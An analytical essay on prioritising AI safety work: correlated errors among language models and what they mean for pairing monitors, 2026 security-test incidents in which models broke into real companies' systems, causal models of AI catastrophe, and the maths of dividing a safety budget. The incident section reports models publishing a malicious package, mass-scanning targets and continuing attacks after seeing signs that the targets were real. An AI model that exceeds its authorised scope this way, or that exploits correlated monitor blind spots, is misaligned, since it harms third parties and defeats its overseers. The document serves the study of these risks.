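Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets covered 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

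In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This measures whether models that are wrong agree, which is slightly different from whether they are wrong at the same time, but both can make a majority vote wrong. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often didn't select it.

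Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked directly at simultaneous errors. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted answers. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small models with two kinds of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

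n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The average verdict of ten judges with ρ = 0.21 varies about as much as that of 3.5 independent judges. This doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of the small models was much lower, averaging 0.07.

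These figures can reverse the choice of a second monitor. Suppose an AI system's dangerous actions get through only if two monitors both miss them, and the first is a leading model that misses 8% of them. If the second also misses 8% and the correlation is 0.56, both miss about 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. If the second is instead a small model that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, both miss about 3.6%. The small model is the better backup here, although it misses more than four times as many dangerous actions on its own.

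The small model would probably also raise many more false alarms, and the advantage depends on how the monitors' verdicts are combined. In Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of six leading and five small models. The mixed group did better on a second dataset, at 71.3% against 68%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) addresses the same choice by assuming that a hidden common factor influences every model's errors. This factor is much like society's competence in the three-success example, but it varies on a continuous scale.

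Errors also coincide when models estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. By the same formula, thirty estimates with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent estimates would have reduced it by at least 74%.

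In the same experiment, two estimates from one model were almost unrelated once the researchers allowed for the average error on each question and in each run. The correlation came from an error that the estimates on a question shared, so drawing more estimates couldn't average it out. Similarly, the three successes in the competence example are strongly correlated for someone who doesn't know whether society is competent, but independent for someone who does.

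*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Any two sensible forecasters will also err together when something surprising happens, so correlated errors don't necessarily mean that they reason alike.

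The causes of these correlations are mostly unknown. Models may have learned from similar text, the questions may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging system, and could not separate explanations such as overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters. Some patterns come from the test itself. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied the related problem of whether models tend to get certain questions right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model.

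The evidence is fairly strong that models from several companies are less independent of each other than their number suggests. The evidence is much weaker on how often those models would miss the same attempt at deception, because most of these experiments used exam questions, estimates and ratings.

### The test breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Meta and Google were among them, and in both cases the contractor Irregular had run the tests.

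Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, which it used to exploit a weakness in another company's service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model had mistakenly been given internet access. It guessed passwords in one case and found publicly posted credentials in the other two. Irregular confirmed that the security issues were the same as in the other companies' incidents.

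OpenAI (2026) described the same two mistakes, a name that matched a real domain and unintended internet access, in its own tests with Irregular. The breaches therefore illustrate a shared cause that affected four developers who had trained their models separately. That cause was in the contractor's test environment, so the breaches provide little evidence about whether the models themselves share flaws.

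The accounts differ on how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and says the later disclosures all refer to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three different scenarios, and the matching name appears in only one. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one. All three involved the unintended internet access, so it is a better candidate for the common cause than the name.

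The beta-factor model would fit these events badly, because the shared cause didn't lead to a breach every time. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Anthropic's models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped.

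But the mistake probably weakened several safeguards at once, because Claude's own caution and its human supervision both depended on the same false belief that it had no internet access. Anthropic had told Claude this, so Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the access was open, and Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal it.

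An estimate of how often AI tests go wrong shouldn't count the four companies in these breaches as four independent cases. The number of companies affected may not be final. On August 7, before Google's confirmation, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July had a different cause. OpenAI's models got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, so correcting Irregular's network settings would not have prevented that breach.

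## Whether acting on one factor changes the others

When two failures tend to occur together, preventing one may also prevent the other, or it may leave the other just as likely. The two cases can have the same correlation but differ in causal dependence, which is whether acting on one factor changes another. Two people who agree on every probability can still rank interventions differently because they disagree about causal dependence.

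### Learning that a failure is absent and making it absent

A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that a house isn't on fire, so someone who comes home to silence should think a fire less likely. They shouldn't draw that conclusion if they have just removed the alarm's battery, because that silences the alarm without putting out any fire.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this difference. P(fire | silent) is the probability of a fire given that somebody finds the alarm silent. P(fire | do(silent)) is the probability of a fire if somebody makes it silent. To calculate the second, you draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, delete every arrow that points to the alarm, set the alarm to silent, and leave the rest unchanged. PyCon DE's *On Interventional Generalisation*, a conference talk summary, describes deleting the arrows as breaking the links from a variable's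 parents (its direct causes).

The arrows leading away from the alarm stay in place. If the alarm would have woken the family, removing its battery means they sleep through a fire. So removing the battery doesn't affect whether there is a fire, but it does affect what happens afterwards.

### One correlation and three rankings

Suppose catastrophe happens if either AI companies race one another recklessly or research on making their systems safe fails. There is a 50% chance of a reckless race. The research fails 90% of the time if there is a race and 10% of the time if there isn't. Both therefore happen 45% of the time, and each happens alone 5% of the time. Neither happens the remaining 45% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 55%.

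A funder's estimate of the risk should fall to 10% if she learns either that there is no race or that the research has succeeded. But the effect of paying to prevent either the race or the failure of the research depends on why the two occur together.

Racing might cause the research to fail, because companies in a hurry don't give their researchers enough time. If so, preventing the race would cut the chance of failed research to 10%, but making sure the research succeeds would leave the chance of a race at 50%.

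The influence could also run the other way, from safety research to the race. Without a safety method that everyone trusts, each company might expect its rivals to be careless and try to build advanced AI before they do. Making the research succeed would then reduce the pressure to race, but stopping the race would not help the research.

The two failures might instead share a cause, with neither affecting the other. For example, governments that are bad at regulating technology might both allow a race and neglect the research. Preventing one failure would then leave the probability of the other at 50%.

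| Why the failures go together | Risk after preventing the race | Risk after rescuing the research |
|---|---|---|
| Racing makes the research fail | 10% | 50% |
| Failed research makes companies race | 50% | 10% |
| Bad government causes both | 50% | 50% |

In the notation of the invariance proof, all three rows have the same φ and P and differ only in Pₐ, the probabilities after an intervention. More data on how often the two failures occur together would not help the funder choose between the rows, because all three predict the same frequency.

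The direction of influence matters less if catastrophe requires both failures. The risk is then 45%, and preventing either failure brings it to zero in every row. A project that works half the time, at random, halves the risk to 22.5% whichever failure it targets. So a funder facing such a risk can ignore the direction if her project only blocks its target. But projects often have other effects. For example, a research programme that fails could still convince companies that racing is safe.

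### Causal models of AI catastrophe

A few researchers have drawn diagrams of how the causes of an AI catastrophe might connect. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, model an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate humanity. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

- such self-improvement is possible
- people build an AI that can start it, which they call a seed AI
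- containment fails
- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

These conditions form a fault tree like the one for the car that won't start. Barrett and Baum combine the tree with an influence diagram, whose arrows run from possible actions to the conditions they would affect. The tree supplies φ, and the arrows are a first step towards Pₐ.

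Some actions affect more than one factor. A board that reviews risky research could stop a project from building a seed AI, and could require other projects to contain whatever they build. Suppose that, wherever it has authority, the board halves both the chance that a seed AI is built and the chance that containment fails. It would then cut the risk from those projects by three quarters. But Barrett and Baum warn that a national board may have no authority abroad and may not know about secret projects. If 40% of the risk comes from projects outside the board's reach, 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4, or 55%, of the original risk remains. Averaging the board's effect on each condition across all projects, then multiplying, would give 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is too low because the same projects escape both controls.

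One of the claimed links has opposing effects on risk. If people build a seed AI earlier, they will probably have slower hardware and less advanced software, so its self-improvement may be gradual enough for them to intervene. But they will also have had less time to work out how to give it safe goals. Suppose the other four conditions hold and, with a late start, containment fails 90% of the time and attempts at safe goals fail 50% of the time, for a risk of 45%. If an early start changed those failure rates to 60% and 80%, the risk would be 48%, so delay would reduce it slightly. If the early start raised the failure rate for safe goals to only 70%, the risk would be 42%, so delay would increase it.

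Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, and in places they also leave open how causes combine. They don't know whether safe goals require measures both before launch and during self-improvement or whether either would be enough, so they mark this junction "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. Suppose the measures before launch fail 50% of the time and the later ones fail 80% of the time, independently. If the goals are unsafe only when both fail, cutting the failure rate before launch by one percentage point lowers the chance of unsafe goals by 0.8 points, and the same cut to the later failure rate lowers it by 0.5 points. If either failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, the reductions are 0.2 and 0.5 points. A funder can therefore choose without knowing which rule holds. At the same cost per point, she should fund the measures before launch if she thinks it more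 likely than not that both have to fail.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to model a wider set of claims, including the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate to one another. The model builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and its software can include probability estimates.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later article from the project, turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model. Users set the probability of each premise with a slider, and the software multiplies the probabilities. Lowering the slider for the difficulty of alignment doesn't move the slider for deployment. Users can therefore see what a lower estimate would imply, but not what would happen if somebody made alignment easier. Easier alignment might, for example, encourage companies to deploy sooner.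 The software treats the estimates as independent, though the project's modellers say they probably aren't.

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to convert written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each factor depends on others. Meyer wants to use these networks to evaluate policies. He reports converting Carlsmith's argument successfully, but calls the method imperfect and its validation preliminary.

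Such networks are difficult to use for choosing policies because their arrows needn't represent causes. The numbers in the two-failure example fit equally well whether the arrow runs from racing to failed research or the other way. A program can extract a probability from the sentence "if companies race, the research will probably fail", but inferring whether stopping the race would help requires a further statement from the writer, who may be wrong.

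Other recent work describes the causal steps without estimating their strength. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces risks forward from a system's capabilities or backward from the harm, and includes mechanisms that amplify a risk along the way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws flowcharts from example scenarios. A funder could use these to find places to intervene, but to rank those places she would need some idea of how much each step affects the next.

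### Accidents, races and bans

Many priorities in AI safety depend on claims about how technical progress, competition, coordination and warning signs affect one another. The table lists some of these claims and the reasons given for each, using Barrett and Baum's model and *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne.

| Claimed link | Who claims it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Building self-improving AI earlier makes it easier to contain | Barrett and Baum | Earlier hardware and software would be slower |
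| Building it earlier makes its goals less likely to be safe | Barrett and Baum | There would be less time to design them |
| Competition makes a ban harder to agree | *AI Survival Stories* | Each developer gains by continuing, while everyone shares the risk |
| Wider use of AI makes its development harder to stop | *AI Survival Stories* | People will build AI into their economies and daily lives |
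| Safe systems lead researchers to build more powerful ones | *AI Survival Stories* | Developers have already moved on from systems that posed little danger |
| Accidents make a ban more likely | *AI Survival Stories* | Disasters have set back other technologies |

Nobody in the table has measured how strong these links are. The best historical evidence is for the link from accidents to bans. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States, although it injured nobody. As counterexamples, they note that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, but neither has led to a general ban.

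These cases show that bans sometimes follow accidents, but it is harder to know what would have happened without the accidents. Airships also had to compete with aeroplanes, and reactors were expensive. A comparison that ignores such pressures will attribute some of their effects to the accident.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. A near miss might also be enough. Small accidents are more likely to happen but less likely to lead to a ban, so the chance of getting a ban this way depends on both probabilities.

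If accidents do lead to bans, preventing an accident can also prevent a ban. In a hypothetical scenario, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody halts AI development. In 2040, developers release a more powerful system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Whether the technology was a mistake depends on how much the disaster would have raised the chance of a ban. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% without a ban and 2% with one, and that the destruction of the city would raise the chance of a ban from 10% to 40%. The risk of extinction is then 18.2% if the technology merely prevents the disaster and 12.8% if the disaster happens. But if the disaster would raise the chance of a ban only to 12%, preventing it increases the risk of extinction by less than half a percentage point.

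The technology might also help with later systems. With the original figures, if the technology lowers the risk without a ban from 20% to 14%, the total risk is 12.8% whether or not the city survives. If it lowers the risk without a ban below 14%, it reduces the chance of extinction as well as saving the city.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that people who hope to use accidents to win support for a ban may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing systems before release, since licensing prevents more accidents. Someone who doubts that accidents lead to bans wouldn't have this reason. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they acknowledge that preventing a particular accident avoids its direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

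### Safety work that lets AI climb higher

Cappelen and Hawthorne had earlier made a more general argument with Josh Dever in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. If she falls now she may break a few bones, whereas a later fall could kill her, so a friend shouldn't give her the chalk.

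They think safety work may do the same for AI. Their argument has four premises:

- A serious AI failure is certain. They count as a failure any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

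The argument applies when a safety measure pushes two factors in opposite directions, making a failure less likely at each level of power while letting developers reach higher levels. It doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because that doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

The first premise is a very strong assumption. Suppose that without further safety work, AI fails early and has a 5% chance of destroying humanity when it does. With safety work, it fails later and has a 50% chance. If failure is certain either way, the safety work multiplies the risk by ten. But if the safety work also lowers the chance that AI ever fails to below 10%, the risk falls below 5%, and the work is worth doing.

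Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve enough to keep up with the danger from AI. Safety measures depend on people and equipment that sometimes fail. Preventing harm also takes more precision than causing it, so they think the required standard becomes ever harder to meet as AI gets more powerful. Even if powerful AI helps with safety, the danger may occasionally exceed what safety measures can handle, and one such period could be enough for a disaster.

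These are good reasons to expect failure eventually if AI keeps getting more powerful without limit. They are weaker if development stops at some point, because safety then only has to be good enough for AI at that level of power. One reply that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list as needing more work is that people may choose not to build extremely powerful AI.

Another reply is to reduce the damage from a failure instead of trying to prevent it, like putting a net under the climber. They accept that some measures of this kind help. Handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea overall, because although they would let her climb higher, they would also give her something to grab as she fell. But they worry that limiting damage may also affect when failures happen. If it makes the timing less predictable, the average damage can rise even when the average time doesn't change. Suppose damage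 equals the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure after exactly ten years does 100 units of damage, but if the failure is equally likely to come after five or fifteen years, the average is 125.

Critics could also object to judging a policy by the first failure alone. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is still obviously right. They answer that AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way the later attacks are, and that preventing smaller disasters could bring it closer. They suggest that if AI seems safe, investors may provide more money and developers may build dangerous systems sooner. They present this as a possibility and don't estimate how much investment would increase.

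The comparison with the climber also assumes that an early fall ends the climb, as breaking a leg at four feet would. An AI failure that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If developers repaired the system and continued, they would reach the more dangerous level anyway, and the early failure would have added deaths without preventing any. The case for failing early therefore depends on the failure causing a halt, or at least lasting caution. *AI Survival Stories* proposes that a failure could have this effect, but also says that small accidents are unlikely to produce a ban. The early failure would have to be large enough to stop development but still much less harmful than a later one.

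Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a version of this objection in which only a worse failure would end all climbing for good. They call it somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer. They also argue that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, but that doesn't settle whether there will be more climbs after an early fall than after a late one.

The argument is most useful for comparing safety projects. A method that mainly makes AI reliable enough to sell is more like chalk, and one that limits what a failing system can do is more like the handles. A funder who counts only how much each method reduces the chance of failure today would miss that difference.

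### Acting on a common cause

If several failures have the same cause, it can be better to work on that cause than on any one failure. The probabilities in the two-failure example would arise if governments were bad at regulating half the time, and each failure had about a 95% chance under bad governments and about a 5% chance under good ones. Ensuring good government would then cut the risk from 55% to about 10%, while preventing only the race or only the research failure would cut it to 50%.

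The advantage also depends on how many successes humanity needs. In the previous section's example, three successes all depended on whether society was competent. The table compares guaranteeing one of those successes with raising the chance of a competent society from 50% to 60%.

| Humanity survives if it has | Gain from guaranteeing one success | Gain from making competence more likely |
|---|---|---|
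| all three successes | 2.4 points | 8.6 points |
| at least one success | 42.9 points | 8.6 points |

If humanity needs all three successes, raising the chance of competence by three percentage points does more than guaranteeing one success. If one success is enough, guaranteeing it is slightly better than guaranteeing that society is competent, because even a competent society has a tiny chance of failing at all three. Soares's argument that general competence links the items on his list therefore supports improving institutions more strongly if nearly everything on the list has to go right.

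Time may also be a common cause. A delay could give researchers longer to solve problems and governments longer to reach agreements, but it can also cancel some of this benefit. According to Barrett and Baum, a seed AI built later may improve itself faster and be harder to contain. A ban may also become harder to agree on if people come to depend on existing AI in the meantime. Delaying all AI use would avoid that dependence but would cost more than delaying only the most powerful systems. A funder who wants to delay AI needs to know how people will use the extra time and which kinds of development will continue.

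A strong correlation is not enough to justify work on a supposed common cause. If racing makes research fail, or failed research makes companies race, improving government might affect neither, and the risk would stay at 55%. Suppose the funder thinks these two explanations and a common cause in government are equally likely. Preventing either racing or failed research would leave an average risk of about 37%, while improving government would leave about 40%. If she still considers the first two explanations equally likely, she should choose government only when she is more than about 39% confident that it is the common cause. These figures assume that all three projects cost the same and fully succeed.

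To find out which explanation is right, she could look for cases where something unrelated changed one of the factors. Suppose a company leaves the race because of a lawsuit over another product. If its safety research then improves, racing was probably holding the research back. But the lawsuit may also have changed the company's budget or managers, which could affect the research directly. She would learn more from several companies that slowed down for different reasons, especially if their research budgets stayed the same.

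## How much a given effort can change each factor

A funder who knows how much each factor matters still has to find out how much her money would change it. She can't derive this quantity, the factor's marginal tractability, from any structure function. But the structure function does determine whether she should compare percentage-point changes or proportional changes, and whether funding one project makes the next one worth more or less.

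### Proportional cuts to a conjunctive risk

The catastrophe that requires a misaligned system (50%), deployment despite warnings (40%) and a failure to recover (50%) has a 10% risk. Halving any one of the three probabilities reduces the risk to 5%, because the risk is their product. The same would be true of a list of ten conditions, so a longer list doesn't make each item less worth working on.

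Deployment had the highest Birnbaum measure, 0.25 against 0.20 for misalignment. But halving the probability of misalignment lowers it by 25 percentage points, and halving the probability of deployment lowers it by only 20, so either change lowers the overall risk by five points. If every project halves its own factor, the projects reduce the risk equally and can be ranked only by price.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this to extinction in general. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive to rebuild if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

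p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. They advise asking which of the three probabilities a given sum can halve most often.

Comparing cuts in percentage points would be misleading. If c is 20%, g is 90% and e is 50%, then p is 9%. Taking ten points off c halves p to 4.5%, while taking ten points off g lowers it only to 8%.

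A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Once it has caused a catastrophe, almost nothing can stop the catastrophe from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For AI, resilience may be the difficult layer. They warn that an agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans to survive. The same formula applies to both risks, but the probability that is cheapest to reduce may differ.

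Measuring a project's effect as a proportional cut also helps separate disagreements about the size of a risk from disagreements about priorities. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems' power-seeking would grow until it disempowered everyone, and the superforecasters gave 5%. A project that halves this probability halves the total risk on either estimate. A project that lowers it by two percentage points removes a twentieth of the risk on Carlsmith's estimate and two fifths on the superforecasters'. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could therefore rank the second project differently even if they agreed on what it would achieve.

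Whether to spend on one layer or several depends on how quickly the cost of each further halving rises. The prices in this table are hypothetical.

| | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $10m | $20m | $40m |
| Response | $15m | $30m | $60m |
| Resilience | $25m | $50m | $100m |

A funder with $10m should spend it all on prevention. With $70m, she could halve the risk three times through prevention alone, leaving an eighth of the original risk. Or she could halve it twice through prevention and once each through response and resilience, leaving a sixteenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also conclude that spreading money over all three layers tends to be best only when the budget is fairly large.

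Some measures strengthen several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give better global governance as an example. A measure that cut each of the three probabilities by 20% would nearly halve their product, p, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. They acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Halving g would then increase e, and p would fall by less than half.

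### Removing one of several sufficient risks

When any one of several risks is enough to cause catastrophe, halving the probability of one no longer halves the total, because the others could still cause it. Suppose two independent risks have probabilities of 10% and 90%, which makes the total 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one point, to 90%, while removing the larger one lowers it by 81 points, to 10%.

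| How the two risks are related | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% risk | Gain from removing the 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |
| They are independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
| The smaller happens only when the larger does | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |

The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it lowers the total risk 81 times as much if the two are independent. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020) that such effects make little difference when all the risks are close to zero. For example, if the independent risks are 1% and 9%, removing them lowers the total by 0.91 and 8.91 percentage points respectively, a ratio of 9.8 to one instead of nine to one. The effect therefore matters a great deal to someone who shares Soares's view that ruin is over 90% likely,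 but hardly at all to someone who thinks every route to catastrophe is improbable.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out how to divide a budget between independent risks when humanity has to survive them all. In one example, the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the first change increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6% and the second increases it only to 3.2%.

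Here the funder should compare proportional increases in survival, as she compared proportional cuts in failure for a conjunctive risk. To rank risks, Elga and colleagues divide the chance of surviving each one by the number of percentage points that a dollar adds to that chance. If every dollar adds the same amount, this gives the cost of doubling the chance of survival. The money should go first to the risk where this cost is lowest.

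Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one risk and a 48% chance of surviving another, and $10m raises either chance by three percentage points. A funder with $100m should spend the first $60m on the more dangerous risk, which raises the chance of surviving it to 48%, then split the other $40m equally, which raises both chances to 54%. If the two risks never happened together, a point would be worth the same for either risk, and the funder should buy whichever points cost least.

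Ord proposes that if a set of risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord spends much of the book estimating probabilities and hardly any of it estimating tractability, though he admits that tractability is a key consideration.

Calling risks "equally tractable" also rests on an unstated assumption about how returns diminish. Spending in proportion to the size of each risk is right for small risks if every doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of the original risk. Suppose instead that each further $10m halves the risk it is spent on, and that two mutually exclusive risks start at 8% and 1%. With $90m, spending in proportion puts $80m into the larger risk and $10m into the smaller, leaving a total risk of about 0.53%.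 Putting $60m into the larger and $30m into the smaller leaves only 0.25%. The two risks are equally tractable in the sense that the same amount of money halves either, but spending in proportion leaves about twice as much risk as necessary.

### Complements and substitutes

Two projects are complements if doing one makes the other worth more, and substitutes if it makes the other worth less. Suppose two independent failures each have a 50% chance of happening, and a funder can rule out either or both.

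| Catastrophe happens if | Survival with neither ruled out | With one ruled out | With both ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| either failure happens | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| both failures happen | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Ruling out one failure adds 25 points in both rows. Ruling out the other as well adds another 50 points in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. The projects are therefore complements if either failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and substitutes if both are needed.

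If either failure alone is enough to cause catastrophe, doing both projects gains more than the sum of their separate gains, and the difference is the probability that both failures would have happened. If catastrophe requires both failures, doing both projects gains less than the sum by that same probability. With the figures above, the difference is 25 percentage points in both cases. If each failure had a 1% chance, it would be 0.01 percentage points. So in a disjunctive model with rare failures, a funder can roughly judge each project on its own.

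When the failures are likely, judging projects one at a time makes nearly all of them look ineffective. In the earlier list of fifteen independent things that must all go right, each with an 85% chance, the chance of survival is about 8.7%, and guaranteeing one item adds only 1.5 percentage points. If the other fourteen are already guaranteed, guaranteeing the last one adds 15 points. Guaranteeing seven of the fifteen raises the chance of survival to about 27%, which still leaves catastrophe much more likely than not. The same numbers could therefore be used to say that closing half the gaps achieves little or that it triples humanity's chances.

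How much a funder should pay for one item on such a list therefore depends on what she expects other people to do about the rest. This gives funders a reason to coordinate, but not a reason to do nothing, since somebody has to go first.

A single model can contain both complements and substitutes. Under the earlier rule, humanity survives if the AI system is aligned, or if monitors notice misbehaviour and operators can shut the system down. If each of these three things has an independent 50% chance, the risk is 37.5%. Guaranteeing that monitors notice lowers the risk by 12.5 points, and so does guaranteeing that operators can shut the system down. Guaranteeing both removes the risk entirely, so these two projects are complements. Guaranteeing alignment also removes all of the risk, and is a substitute for both projects because neither can then lower the risk further.

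Whether two projects are complements depends on four numbers: the risk with neither project, with each one alone, and with both. The invariance proof shows that rewriting the model in an equivalent form leaves all four the same, so it can't change whether the projects are complements. If a funder finds that her two projects are complements in terms of survival but substitutes in terms of catastrophe, she has either changed the rule for classifying them or made a mistake.

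She might also have switched between measuring reductions in proportions and in percentage points. Halving a conjunctive risk of 10% removes five percentage points, but halving it again removes only 2.5. She needs percentage points to compare work on AI with work on pandemics, and by that measure work on a conjunctive risk becomes less valuable as other people reduce the risk.

### Concentrating or spreading a budget

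Funders have reason to spread money across interventions that are complements and to concentrate it when they are substitutes. Suppose two independent failures each have a 50% chance, and a funder can afford to cut their probabilities by a total of 40 percentage points, with each point costing the same.

| Catastrophe happens if | Risk if she takes all 40 points off one failure | Risk if she takes 20 points off each |
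|---|---|---|
| both failures happen | 5% | 9% |
| either failure happens | 55% | 51% |

Someone dividing effort between preventing two failures should put all of it into one if catastrophe requires both, and should work on both if either is enough. This is the strongest argument that conjunctive and disjunctive descriptions call for different strategies. But the difference comes from which failures are enough to cause catastrophe, not from how the risk is described, and it holds only if the effort needed to lower a failure's probability by a given amount stays the same.

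Suppose each point of reduction costs twice as much after the first 20 points on any one failure. The same budget then takes only 30 points off a single failure, and the risk in the top row is 10% if she concentrates her money and 9% if she spreads it. Spreading is now the better choice in both rows. Returns probably diminish in most kinds of research and policy work, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can recommend spreading a large budget even though their model is conjunctive.

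Correlation may again favour concentrating effort on one layer of protection, because there is little point in adding a second that fails along with the first. *What are the odds?* (2025) raises this possibility in reply to the paper on survival stories.

People don't seem to be good at these decisions. Elga and colleagues asked participants to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and to divide $100 million among three independent risks. Participants were told how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its probability. Across three versions of the experiment, the 2,072 people who passed an attention check spread the money more evenly, on average, than they should have. They rightly gave more to risks that money would reduce more, but not nearly enough extra to risks that humanity was unlikely to survive.

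The experiment also tested the effect of wording. One version described how much the money would lower the chance of each disaster, and the others described how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding it. Elga and colleagues found no significant difference in how people divided the money, which counts against the view that equivalent descriptions lead to different priorities.

Some of the evidence that wording made no difference is weaker than it looks. One test compared the average share of the budget given to a risk under each wording, but it could not have found a difference, because three shares of one budget always average a third. A later analysis allowed for this and still found nothing significant. However, the correlation between people's choices and the best choices was 0.74 when the wording was about disasters and 0.52 when it was about avoiding them. So the wording may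 have had some effect, even if it didn't simply shift money from one kind of risk to another. The participants also received all the probabilities, whereas people reading about AI have to supply their own, so the wording can influence them more.

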